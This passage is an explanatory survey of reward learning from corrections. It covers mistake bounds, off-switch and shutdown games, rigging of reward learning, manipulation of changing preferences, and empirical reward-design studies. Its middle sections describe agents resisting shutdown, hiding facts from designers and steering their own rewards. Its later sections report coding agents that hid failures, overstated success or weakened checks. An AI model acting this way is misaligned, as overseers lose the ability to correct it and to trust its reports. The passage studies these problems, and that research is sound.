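| Children on lawn | Street (0.5, 0), lawn (0, 0.5) | −0.30 | −0.45 | Street | Noise weight exceeds lawn weight by more than 0.2 |

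No pair of weights meets both conditions. If children are present on half the days, the robot is wrong on half the days on average, whatever weights it uses. If they happen to be present whenever it chooses the lawn and absent whenever it chooses the street, it is wrong every day.

The mistake bound of Amin and colleagues holds only if the reward is an exact weighted sum of the agent's features. More rounds can't make up for a missing feature, but adding it raises the bound only modestly. If the robot treats a lawn with children as a third kind of place, the bound rises from 16 mistakes to 24.

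Giving every state its own reward doesn't avoid the problem if the list of states leaves out the children. But if the list includes every detail that might matter, d becomes very large, and the agent may need very many corrections.

### Using the bound as an alarm

With ten unknown weights and a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that uses the centre of gravity can make at most 80 mistakes if all the assumptions hold, so an 81st mistake proves that at least one assumption is false. The designer may have given a false demonstration, changed her mind, or patched the reward without labelling the patch. The agent may lack a feature or have a wrong map, or one of the designer's weights may lie outside the assumed range of −1 to 1. The count doesn't show which of these has happened. The threshold depends on the method and is 181 mistakes for an agent that uses the approximate centres described earlier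 and 1,064 for the ellipsoid algorithm.

Checking whether any set of weights satisfies all the stored corrections gives an earlier warning. If one did, it could replace θ* in the proof, and the agent could not have made more than 80 mistakes. The check must therefore find a contradiction by the 81st mistake at the latest. With the missing feature, it finds one at the second correction, and with the false demonstration, on the third day.

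The check can also narrow down the cause. By Helly's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, if no point in d dimensions satisfies every linear condition in a list, then some d + 1 or fewer of those conditions contradict each other. With ten weights, the designer would have to look at no more than 11 corrections. For the courier robot, she would look at two, one from a day with children on the lawn and one from a day without, and she might see at once what the robot was missing.

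The absence of an alarm proves much less. The designer who exaggerated noise would never set it off, because a weight of −0.9 explains everything she does. Kitaoka's finite bound on mistakes requires one set of weights under which each of the expert's choices beats every alternative by a fixed margin. A single false choice can rule out any such set. Even if one exists, it need not be the expert's true weights. An agent that has stopped making mistakes has therefore found weights that predict the designer's corrections well enough, but these may still differ from what she wants.

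### Losses the designer does not notice

Amin and colleagues write that if a policy is suboptimal but the designer doesn't notice, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". The goal in their model is to surprise her as rarely as possible, and she can't be surprised by something she doesn't notice. The argument is convincing when she has seen the whole result and is content with it, because there is then little reason to insist that her reward was really lower.

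It is much less convincing when she hasn't seen the result. The loss in the model depends on θ* + R, not on what she observes. If she would have objected to the ruts in a lawn on seeing them, she has lost something even if she never looks. Paes Leme and colleagues count errors this way in contextual search, where the learner suffers a loss in each round but is never told its size. But their learner still gets an answer every round, while an agent gets no correction if its designer notices nothing.

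How much the missed losses matter depends on why the designer misses them. Suppose she notices each mistake with probability p, whatever kind it is. The agent can make at most 80 mistakes that she notices, so the expected total number of mistakes is at most 80/p. This bound is 160 if she notices half of them and 800 if she notices one in ten. More rounds still help, because the agent still learns the same things, only more slowly.

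If the designer never sees a certain kind of loss, the total loss has no limit. After its first correction, the courier robot believed that she liked it to drive over lawns, and it learned otherwise only because she objected to the muddy crossing on the second day. Suppose she can hear the street from her office but can't see the lawn. The robot then crosses the muddy lawn every time and loses 0.15 per trip. After 1,000 such days the total loss is 150, but the record shows only one mistake, from the first morning. Her one correction also moved the damage from the street to a place where she wouldn't notice it.

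No analysis of the record can reveal this, because the corrections she did give are all true. She has to inspect some trips from start to finish, including ones that seem to have gone well. If she picks them at random, she has some chance of noticing any kind of loss, as long as the agent can't influence what she sees.

The 2017 algorithm changes nothing when the designer accepts a proposal, so her silence doesn't introduce errors. An agent that treated silence as approval would learn faster from an attentive designer but could learn the wrong preferences from a distracted one. Suppose the robot takes the street on an ordinary day when the lawn would have been better by 0.2, and the designer is away. If the robot takes her silence to mean that it lost no more than 0.1, it concludes that the lawn weight exceeds the noise weight by at most 0.2. The true difference is 0.4, so the robot would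 rule out her real preferences without having received a false correction.

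## When the agent can influence the corrections

Random inspections only work if the agent can't affect what the designer sees or how she responds. An agent that treats the reward she has written as final loses when she rewrites it and so gains by preventing a rewrite, whereas one that treats the reward as evidence about θ* gets useful information from a rewrite.

### An agent that treats its reward as final

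Suppose the lawn is fenced off for 100 days, each step at the door earns 0.6, and the courier robot maximizes only this delivery reward. Under that reward, the street is worth 0.3 a day and the footpath 0.15. If the designer adds a noise penalty that moves the robot to the footpath, it loses 0.15 a day by its old reward, or 15 over the 100 days. It would therefore give up any amount of this reward below 15 to stop her from finding out about the noise, for example by waiting each day until she has left the office.

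Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such conflicts to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would state what an agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some terms. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. But people fill many of the gaps in contracts from shared norms. A mover paid by the box will still walk around a vase, because she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. In the 2017 model, the task reward R resembles the written terms and θ* resembles the unwritten ones. An agent that treats R as final ignores the unwritten terms.

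Parties who expect to know more later may deliberately leave gaps in a simple contract and plan to renegotiate it, much as a designer may start with a rough reward and plan to revise it. However, the first contract sets the terms on which they bargain over the second. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer might likewise have to compensate a powerful agent for giving up its old reward. The courier robot is indifferent to the rewrite if the designer offers 15. If she offers less, it still prefers to avoid the rewrite, and if she offers more, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by driving noisily past her window.

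They call a system weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people value and it earns a high reward at their expense. This can happen with any misspecified reward, including the one in the boat race. A strongly strategic system might also rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018 they didn't know whether strongly strategic systems would ever exist.

A compensating reward of exactly 15 would make the robot indifferent, but any small incentive would then decide its choice. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested similar compensation for accepting shutdown. A faulty robot let its operator switch it off when avoiding the button carried a small penalty, but avoided the button when doing so earned a trivial reward. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. Under conditions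 that seem harmless, agents will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds an impossibility result for agents that maximise expected reward and can tamper with it.

The designer can reduce the robot's loss from a correction by promising less reward at the start. If the robot's reward covers only today's delivery, it loses nothing when she changes tomorrow's reward. But then the robot has no reason to plan beyond today.

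### The off-switch game

An agent that treats its reward as evidence can have a reason to welcome correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed this for a single decision. A robot has a plan, but doesn't know the plan's value U to the person it serves. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either approves the plan or switches the robot off. A rational person approves if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

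E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with a software assistant, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value in some range equally likely. Neth objects that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. If the chance of confusing yes and no is higher than the figure in the last column, Rob does better by booking without asking. That column is not from Neth's paper.

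| Range of possible values | Value of booking at once | Value of asking first | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31 percent |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2 percent |

An agent in repeated inverse reinforcement learning moves from the first row towards the second as it learns. As it receives more corrections, it gains less from each new one and tolerates less error.

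Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off when the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person approves, π′ is how fast this probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² shrinks, her errors can do more harm than the robot gains by learning from her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The paper's expected values imply that the robot should act without asking if the expected loss from good plans she would block is greater than the expected harm from bad plans she would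 stop.

The robot can be right to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot judges when to ignore her using its own model of the person and her reward, and that model may be wrong. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error. If it does, it calculates an action's value as 2 + 52θ when the true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The faulty formula gives a positive value for either θ, so the robot ignores the order to shut down. In the 5 percent of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which makes her expected gain from the whole game negative. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order raises her expected gain to 0.9, unless the robot can take a route that avoids the button.

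Some agents might choose not to learn. Neth notes that the inequality assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misled. Planning for the worst case protected the robots in Lavaland from unknown terrain, but similar caution could make an agent less willing to ask.

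Even a rational person may not get the final say if the robot knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

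| User's version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Not asking about the older code benefits the user, but it leaves her with less control if the assistant's information is wrong. Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

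Repeating the game can also lead the robot to ignore a shutdown order, as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows with a game of 100 rounds. When the person orders a shutdown in the first round, the robot learns that its proposal was bad. But it might have a better proposal, and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on. Letting the person also say "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game, fixes this. A correction in the 2017 model already works like this. The post also notes that asking takes the person's time, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

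More recent work has changed other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still defer when several of them interact. An agent that expects a rival to act first has something to lose by waiting.

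### When learning can be steered

An agent that accepts corrections may still try to influence what it learns from them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward while also trying to score well by it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. It's easier to succeed as a banker, so if the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, it will ask its mother, choosing its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

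Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward it expects to end up with. Write e(h) for the average of the rewards that the process considers possible after a complete history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point on,

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, where the sum runs over all the ways the history could continue. If the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, its process meets this condition.

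This condition doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps them, the probability is one half that it will be rewarded for a white win and one half for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

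A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward is a fact about the environment and the agent's actions only help it learn that fact. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because the child then gets the same answer from either one.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases in a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one that learned only what the mother would say.

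| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Its true reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, and the answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

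In the second row, the agent avoids asking because it counts half of the banker's reward until it hears an answer. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that for any riggable process, relabelling the rewards can lead the agent to choose a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward it might learn.

The 2017 model can meet the stronger condition, because θ* is a fixed fact about the designer. The following argument applies a standard property of Bayesian learning. Let P(θ) be the agent's current belief and q any task it might choose. If P(r | θ, q) is the true probability of each reply r, the belief it expects to hold afterwards is

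Σ P(r | q) P(θ | r, q) = Σ P(r | θ, q) P(θ) = P(θ)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of the replies add up to 1. The result doesn't depend on q, and repeating the argument for each round extends the result to any series of tasks. The agent can choose how much it learns, but it can't make its belief move in a particular direction on average.

For example, suppose the courier robot considers every noise weight from −1 to 1 equally likely, so the average is 0. It offers the designer 0.5 a step to stay on the street. With probability 3/4 she stays, which shows that her weight is above −0.5 and raises the average to 0.25. With probability 1/4 she leaves, and the average falls to −0.75. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel, as they would for any other payment.

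The off-switch game depends on the same property. Asking is worthwhile because the robot can choose the best plan after each possible answer, and its beliefs after those answers average out to its initial belief.

The agent can therefore steer what it learns only if its learning rule ignores something it can predict about the designer's replies. Suppose the designer stays on the street whenever the robot plays cheerful music, however much she minds noise. A robot that models this correctly learns nothing from her staying. But if its planner predicts the music's effect while its learning rule counts her staying as proof of a weight above −0.5, the robot can raise its estimate at any time by playing music. The agent can also steer what it learns when the designer makes honest mistakes, if it can predict them and its learning rule ignores them.

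The 2017 algorithm has a gap of this kind, because it learns nothing when the designer accepts a proposal. On the first morning of the worked example, the robot proposed the street because of a small bonus for it. Under the robot's initial beliefs, the designer would object with probability 0.36. Its noise estimate would fall from 0 to −1/3 if she objected and stay at 0 if she accepted, so its expected estimate is −0.12. If the same bonus were for the lawn, the expected estimate would be 0.12. (This calculation is not from the literature.) The gap does no harm while nature picks the tasks, but an agent that picked its own could use it to steer the estimate. Treating silence as approval would close the gap, but only if the designer is attentive. If her corrections are honest, steering can't push the true weights out of the candidate set, so the bound on mistakes still holds.

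Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that can be applied to any learning process. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward a person will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent then has a reason to write the reward itself. It has no such reason if it must instead maximise the reward the person would have written had the agent never been switched on. But the agent then has to work out what she would have written. That reward also can't correct any fault she would discover only by watching the agent, and she was allowed to revise the reward in order to correct such faults. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

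### Preferences that drift

The argument against steering requires θ* to stay fixed, and so do the mistake bounds. Suppose instead that each of the designer's weights can move by up to ρ per round, in directions that nobody can predict. No method can then keep the total number of mistakes finite. (The two derivations below are not from the literature.)

In one example, a single weight starts at 0. For the next 4ε/ρ rounds, nature offers tasks with no real choice, so the agent learns nothing while the weight moves to either 2ε or −2ε, depending on a coin toss. Nature then offers a choice between one unit of that feature and nothing, with a task reward of zero. The agent has to guess, so it is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess loses 2ε, which is enough for a correction. The weight can move from either value to the other in 4ε/ρ rounds, so nature can repeat this forever. The agent makes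 about one mistake every 8ε/ρ rounds on average. With a tolerance of 0.1 and weights that move by at most 0.0001 per delivery, that is one mistake every 8,000 deliveries.

The agent can still limit its rate of mistakes by restarting every ε/(4ρ) rounds. The designer's weights move by at most ε/4 in that time, and the absolute values in v add up to at most 2, so each demonstration still beats the agent's proposal by more than ε/2 under the weights she had at the last restart. The centre-of-gravity bound then holds between restarts with ε/2 in place of ε. For the courier robot, this gives at most 19 mistakes in every 250 deliveries. If her weights move ten times as fast, the bound weakens to 19 in every 25.

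Predictable changes are easier to handle. If the designer minds noise more in winter, the robot can treat winter noise as a separate feature, and the finite bound holds again, with a larger d.

### Agents that change what people want

The agent may cause the drift itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each action change both the state of the world and the person's reward. Under its definition, an agent influences a person if the person's reward changes differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

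In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values seeing one at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values each further one at 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's values at the time and adds up the scores gets a higher total by converting him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. No policy is best under both reward functions, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the converted Bob would want it always to show him them.

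The courier's designer could also change less dramatically. In this invented case, the lawn is fenced off for 100 days and each step at the door earns 1. With her noise weight of −0.6, the street is worth 0.2 a day and the footpath 0.25. But after 30 noisy days she gets used to the noise, her weight rises to −0.2, and the street is worth 0.4 a day. Scored by the rewards she holds on each day, the street earns 34 over the 100 days (6 in the first 30 and 28 in the other 70), while the footpath earns 25.

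Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could pursue when a person's preferences can change. The last column of the table applies them to the courier robot.

| Objective | What counts | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her preferences on each day | Street |
| Final reward | Her preferences on the last day | Street |
| Initial reward | Her preferences on the first day | Footpath |
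| Natural shifts | The preferences she would have had without the robot | Footpath |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences on each day, which the robot must not influence | Footpath |
| Myopic reward | Her preferences today, with no thought for later days | Footpath |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | No version of her may be worse off than without the robot | Either |

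The initial reward can lock in preferences that a person would have outgrown, even though it looks safe here. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns. Retraining may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may state the same ones again. The initial reward can even lead a system to change someone's preferences. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, so his assistant pushes him to become one, and he then hates it.

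Using natural shifts avoids some of this lock-in, but the agent then can't improve on how the person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits influence if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In the courier example, if making no delivery is worth 0, both routes qualify, because the street is worth 20 by her old weights and 40 by her new ones, and the footpath is worth 25 by both. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

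Shortening the agent's planning horizon sometimes helps. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, that a real-time objective rewards influence over a long enough horizon if the best average reward is higher after the change than before it. The courier robot loses 0.05 a day for 30 days and then gains 0.15 a day, so changing the designer's mind increases the robot's total reward only if it plans more than 40 days ahead. But a recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait. With a longer horizon, it would learn to avoid clickbait because clickbait loses users' trust. Carroll and colleagues see clickbait and flattery by language models as signs that deployed systems already influence people in unwanted ways.

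They doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will suit all cases of changing preferences, though people often help each other acceptably without one. A designer can at least decide in advance which changes in her preferences she would accept, since the record of corrections may not reveal them. For example, if the courier robot takes the street for all 100 days, it never makes a recorded mistake. For the first 30 days it loses only 0.05 a day, which is within her tolerance, and after that she prefers the street.

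## What happens when people revise rewards in practice

Real designers often revise their rewards. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to write their most recent reward. The courier robot and Lavaland examples can't show how people revise rewards in practice, because the courier robot's designer is invented and the simulated designers in Lavaland never revised anything.

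### A reward that suits only one learner

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of this habit in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

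The researchers first trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by true score. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical orders and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. With one reward, agents spent about 94,300 steps without hunger over a training run when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 12,600 when it was 0.99. Changing the algorithm mattered as much. Another reward averaged about 139,000 steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

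Next, 30 experts from four US universities each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers then retrained agents on all of these rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final one was right in at least the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that, with at least one algorithm, did much better than the one they kept. One expert dropped a reward that averaged 138,092 steps with DDQN in favour of one that averaged 1,031. It is rather easy to find overfitting this way, since a discarded reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms.

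An invented courier example shows how such a reward can fail. Suppose the robot compares only complete trips, and the designer adds a bonus of 1.2 for each step on the footpath to keep it off the street. The footpath trip is now worth 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.15, and the robot delivers the parcel quietly. She then installs a better planner, which also considers turning round halfway. Pacing the footpath forever is worth 1.2, more than the 1.15 for completing the trip, so the robot never delivers the parcel.

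Many of the experts' rewards would lead even a perfect learner to the wrong behaviour. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, but with food and water in opposite corners only 47 percent did. Most experts had set the numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61 percent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and it then gets −1 for each step it remains hungry, whereas it gets 0.3 at every step if it stays and drinks.

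In the 2017 model, the agent always finds the best policy for its current guess of the reward, so a bad proposal means the guess is wrong. Booth's experts couldn't draw that conclusion, because a bad result could also come from the algorithm. People can also mistakenly adjust the learner when the reward is at fault. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters on flawed rewards and varied the prompts, the length of the history, the amount of exploration and how training assigned credit to actions. None of these changes stopped the reward hacking.

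### Correcting a reward by marking bad behaviour

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a method that keeps the written reward unchanged and learns a correction from users' complaints. ITERS trains an agent for a while, then shows the user the ten runs that score highest under the current reward. The user marks stretches of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong, for example by pointing to the steering. ITERS then makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch, keeping the parts the user cared about and changing the rest. A neural network learns from these variants to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour. That prediction, multiplied by a strength λ, becomes a penalty in the next round of training, so repeated complaints lead to a larger penalty.

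| Environment | Fault in the written reward | Best λ | Stretches marked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Each step forward costs 1 but turning is free, so the agent spins on the spot | 0.1 | 3 |
| Motorway | No penalty for changing lanes | 2 | 123.33 |
| Stock management | No charge for deliveries | 0.5 | 4.34 |

With these values of λ, the agents behaved much like agents trained on the true reward. The motorway task required far more complaints because a car can weave between lanes in many ways. The results depended heavily on λ. On the motorway, values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak to fix the fault within 50 rounds, while in the grid a value of 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because it also penalised good actions. The researchers found these values by hand, so a user of ITERS would have to tune λ instead of the reward.

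Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with a simulated user rather than a real person. The simulated user applied a single rule, such as no more than two lane changes in five steps, and caught every violation in the runs it was shown. ITERS can therefore remove a fault that the user recognises every time. The study did not test whether a learned penalty also works in a new task.

A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), again tested real designers. The researchers asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The practitioners watched 15 pairs of video clips and knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Each time they changed the weights, they all saw each clip's new total reward. Six of them also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their reward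 agreed with the expert's choices.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts when people had the score and 20 percent when they did not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an earlier, easier test in which people only had to pick the better of two finished rewards. They did so 93 percent of the time with the score and 65 percent without it.

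The practitioners in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, about ten times as often as Booth's experts changed rewards. They could do this because they checked their rewards against fixed clips and never had to wait for an agent to train. Using fixed clips also prevents the quirks of a learning algorithm from affecting the comparison. But an agent trained on the new reward may well behave in ways that none of the clips show.

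### Language models as reward designers

Language models can write and revise rewards much faster than people, but they still need someone to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this need a serious limitation of Eureka, which writes eight rewards at a time and revises the best one.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how much the details of such a loop matter. It switched 30 design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version. The paper then tried 24 combinations of choices on four robot-arm tasks and built two new methods from the best one. These ranked first and second across 21 tasks, and still did when the tasks used for development were excluded. A good way of revising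 rewards can therefore carry over to new tasks, though the language model wrote new rewards for each one.

Higher scores didn't always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple robot arms (0.78), but only weakly for care robots (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, which scored about as well. More rounds of revision can't repair this kind of fault, because the loop uses the faulty score to compare revisions.

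Some of the loops replace the benchmark with a model that judges videos of the robot. This failed at first on some tasks because the camera didn't show the part that mattered. People noticed the problem when they watched the videos themselves, and then filmed the robot again from other angles.

A revised reward may also fail against an exploit that didn't exist when the reward was written. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used a computer search to find good settings for twelve reward parameters. The researchers then retrained the agent on the winning reward in a world with a free reset action, which the search had never included. As the title indicates, the reward failed when this shortcut was available.

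### Faults that return in another form

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model revise the reward while training is still running. The main reward comes from a preference model, a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Every five training steps, another language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 answers and looks for bad habits that the preference model seems to reward. It can add one penalty each time. A third model checks every answer against the current penalties, and the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

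r(x, y) = r_pref(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

where r_pref is the preference model's score. The method drops a penalty once it no longer applies to any answer in the sample.

The researchers tested it on counselling conversations and short stories, and used separate benchmarks to measure quality.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end | Preference score near the end |
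|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Preference model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

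GLM 5.2 also graded the counselling benchmark, so it might have given higher scores to answers that followed its own penalties. When another model, Kimi-K3, graded the answers, the scores near the end were 3.59 without penalties and 4.05 with them, so such bias doesn't explain the improvement.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the preference model itself. They added about 15,000 new training pairs to the original 30,000, each with a good answer that had none of the known bad habits and a worse one that had at least one. A language model trained on the repaired reward alone improved and then got worse, as before, but the bad habits found this time were mostly different from the first set.

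The mistake bounds may help explain this result. They limit the number of corrections because the unknown reward has a fixed number of weights, d. If each bad habit needs its own weight, d is at least as large as the number of habits a language model could pick up, and nobody knows that number. The agent in the 2017 model also learns something about all its weights from each correction, whereas a penalty for "Okay" doesn't reduce the use of "galactic".

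### Revising rewards for models in use

Some companies revise rewards for models that people are already using. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. The company can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, users kept 2.28 percent more of the new version's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

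The team reports two reward hacks. Composer has to issue a command in the right format to read a file or run a program, and at first the team threw out every training example with a broken command. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The team then counted broken commands as failures. Later, Composer started to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

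In both cases, the model shifted to failures that nobody recorded, much as the courier robot moved from the street to a lawn its designer couldn't see. The team caught the second hack because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. The team reports that the new reward stabilised this rate, but gives no figures for broken commands before and after the first fix.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in real use because users who want working code will complain, but users can complain only about the hacks they notice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by the research group Transluce, which found that agents in real coding sessions often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. They did so severely in nearly 2 percent of the sessions.

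Removing a faulty reward doesn't always remove what a model has learned from it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. The company later found that a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of all responses, accounted for 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked.

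OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The company had also used some of the model's answers as training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins, which hid the fault in GPT-5.5 without removing it. It also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

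The 2017 model can't represent the lasting effects of earlier rewards, because its agent makes a new plan in every round. If the courier's designer deletes a bad patch, the robot's next route no longer depends on it. But a neural network retains the behavior it learned from earlier rewards until further training removes it.

Attempts to stop more serious hacking have had similarly mixed results. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the actions its agents used to cheat, the agents tried other commands. Penalising particular patterns of cheating reduced it but did not end it. Penalising models for writing about cheating in their reasoning can be worse than doing nothing, because a model may keep cheating but stop writing about it, and the designer then loses one of her best ways to find the fault.

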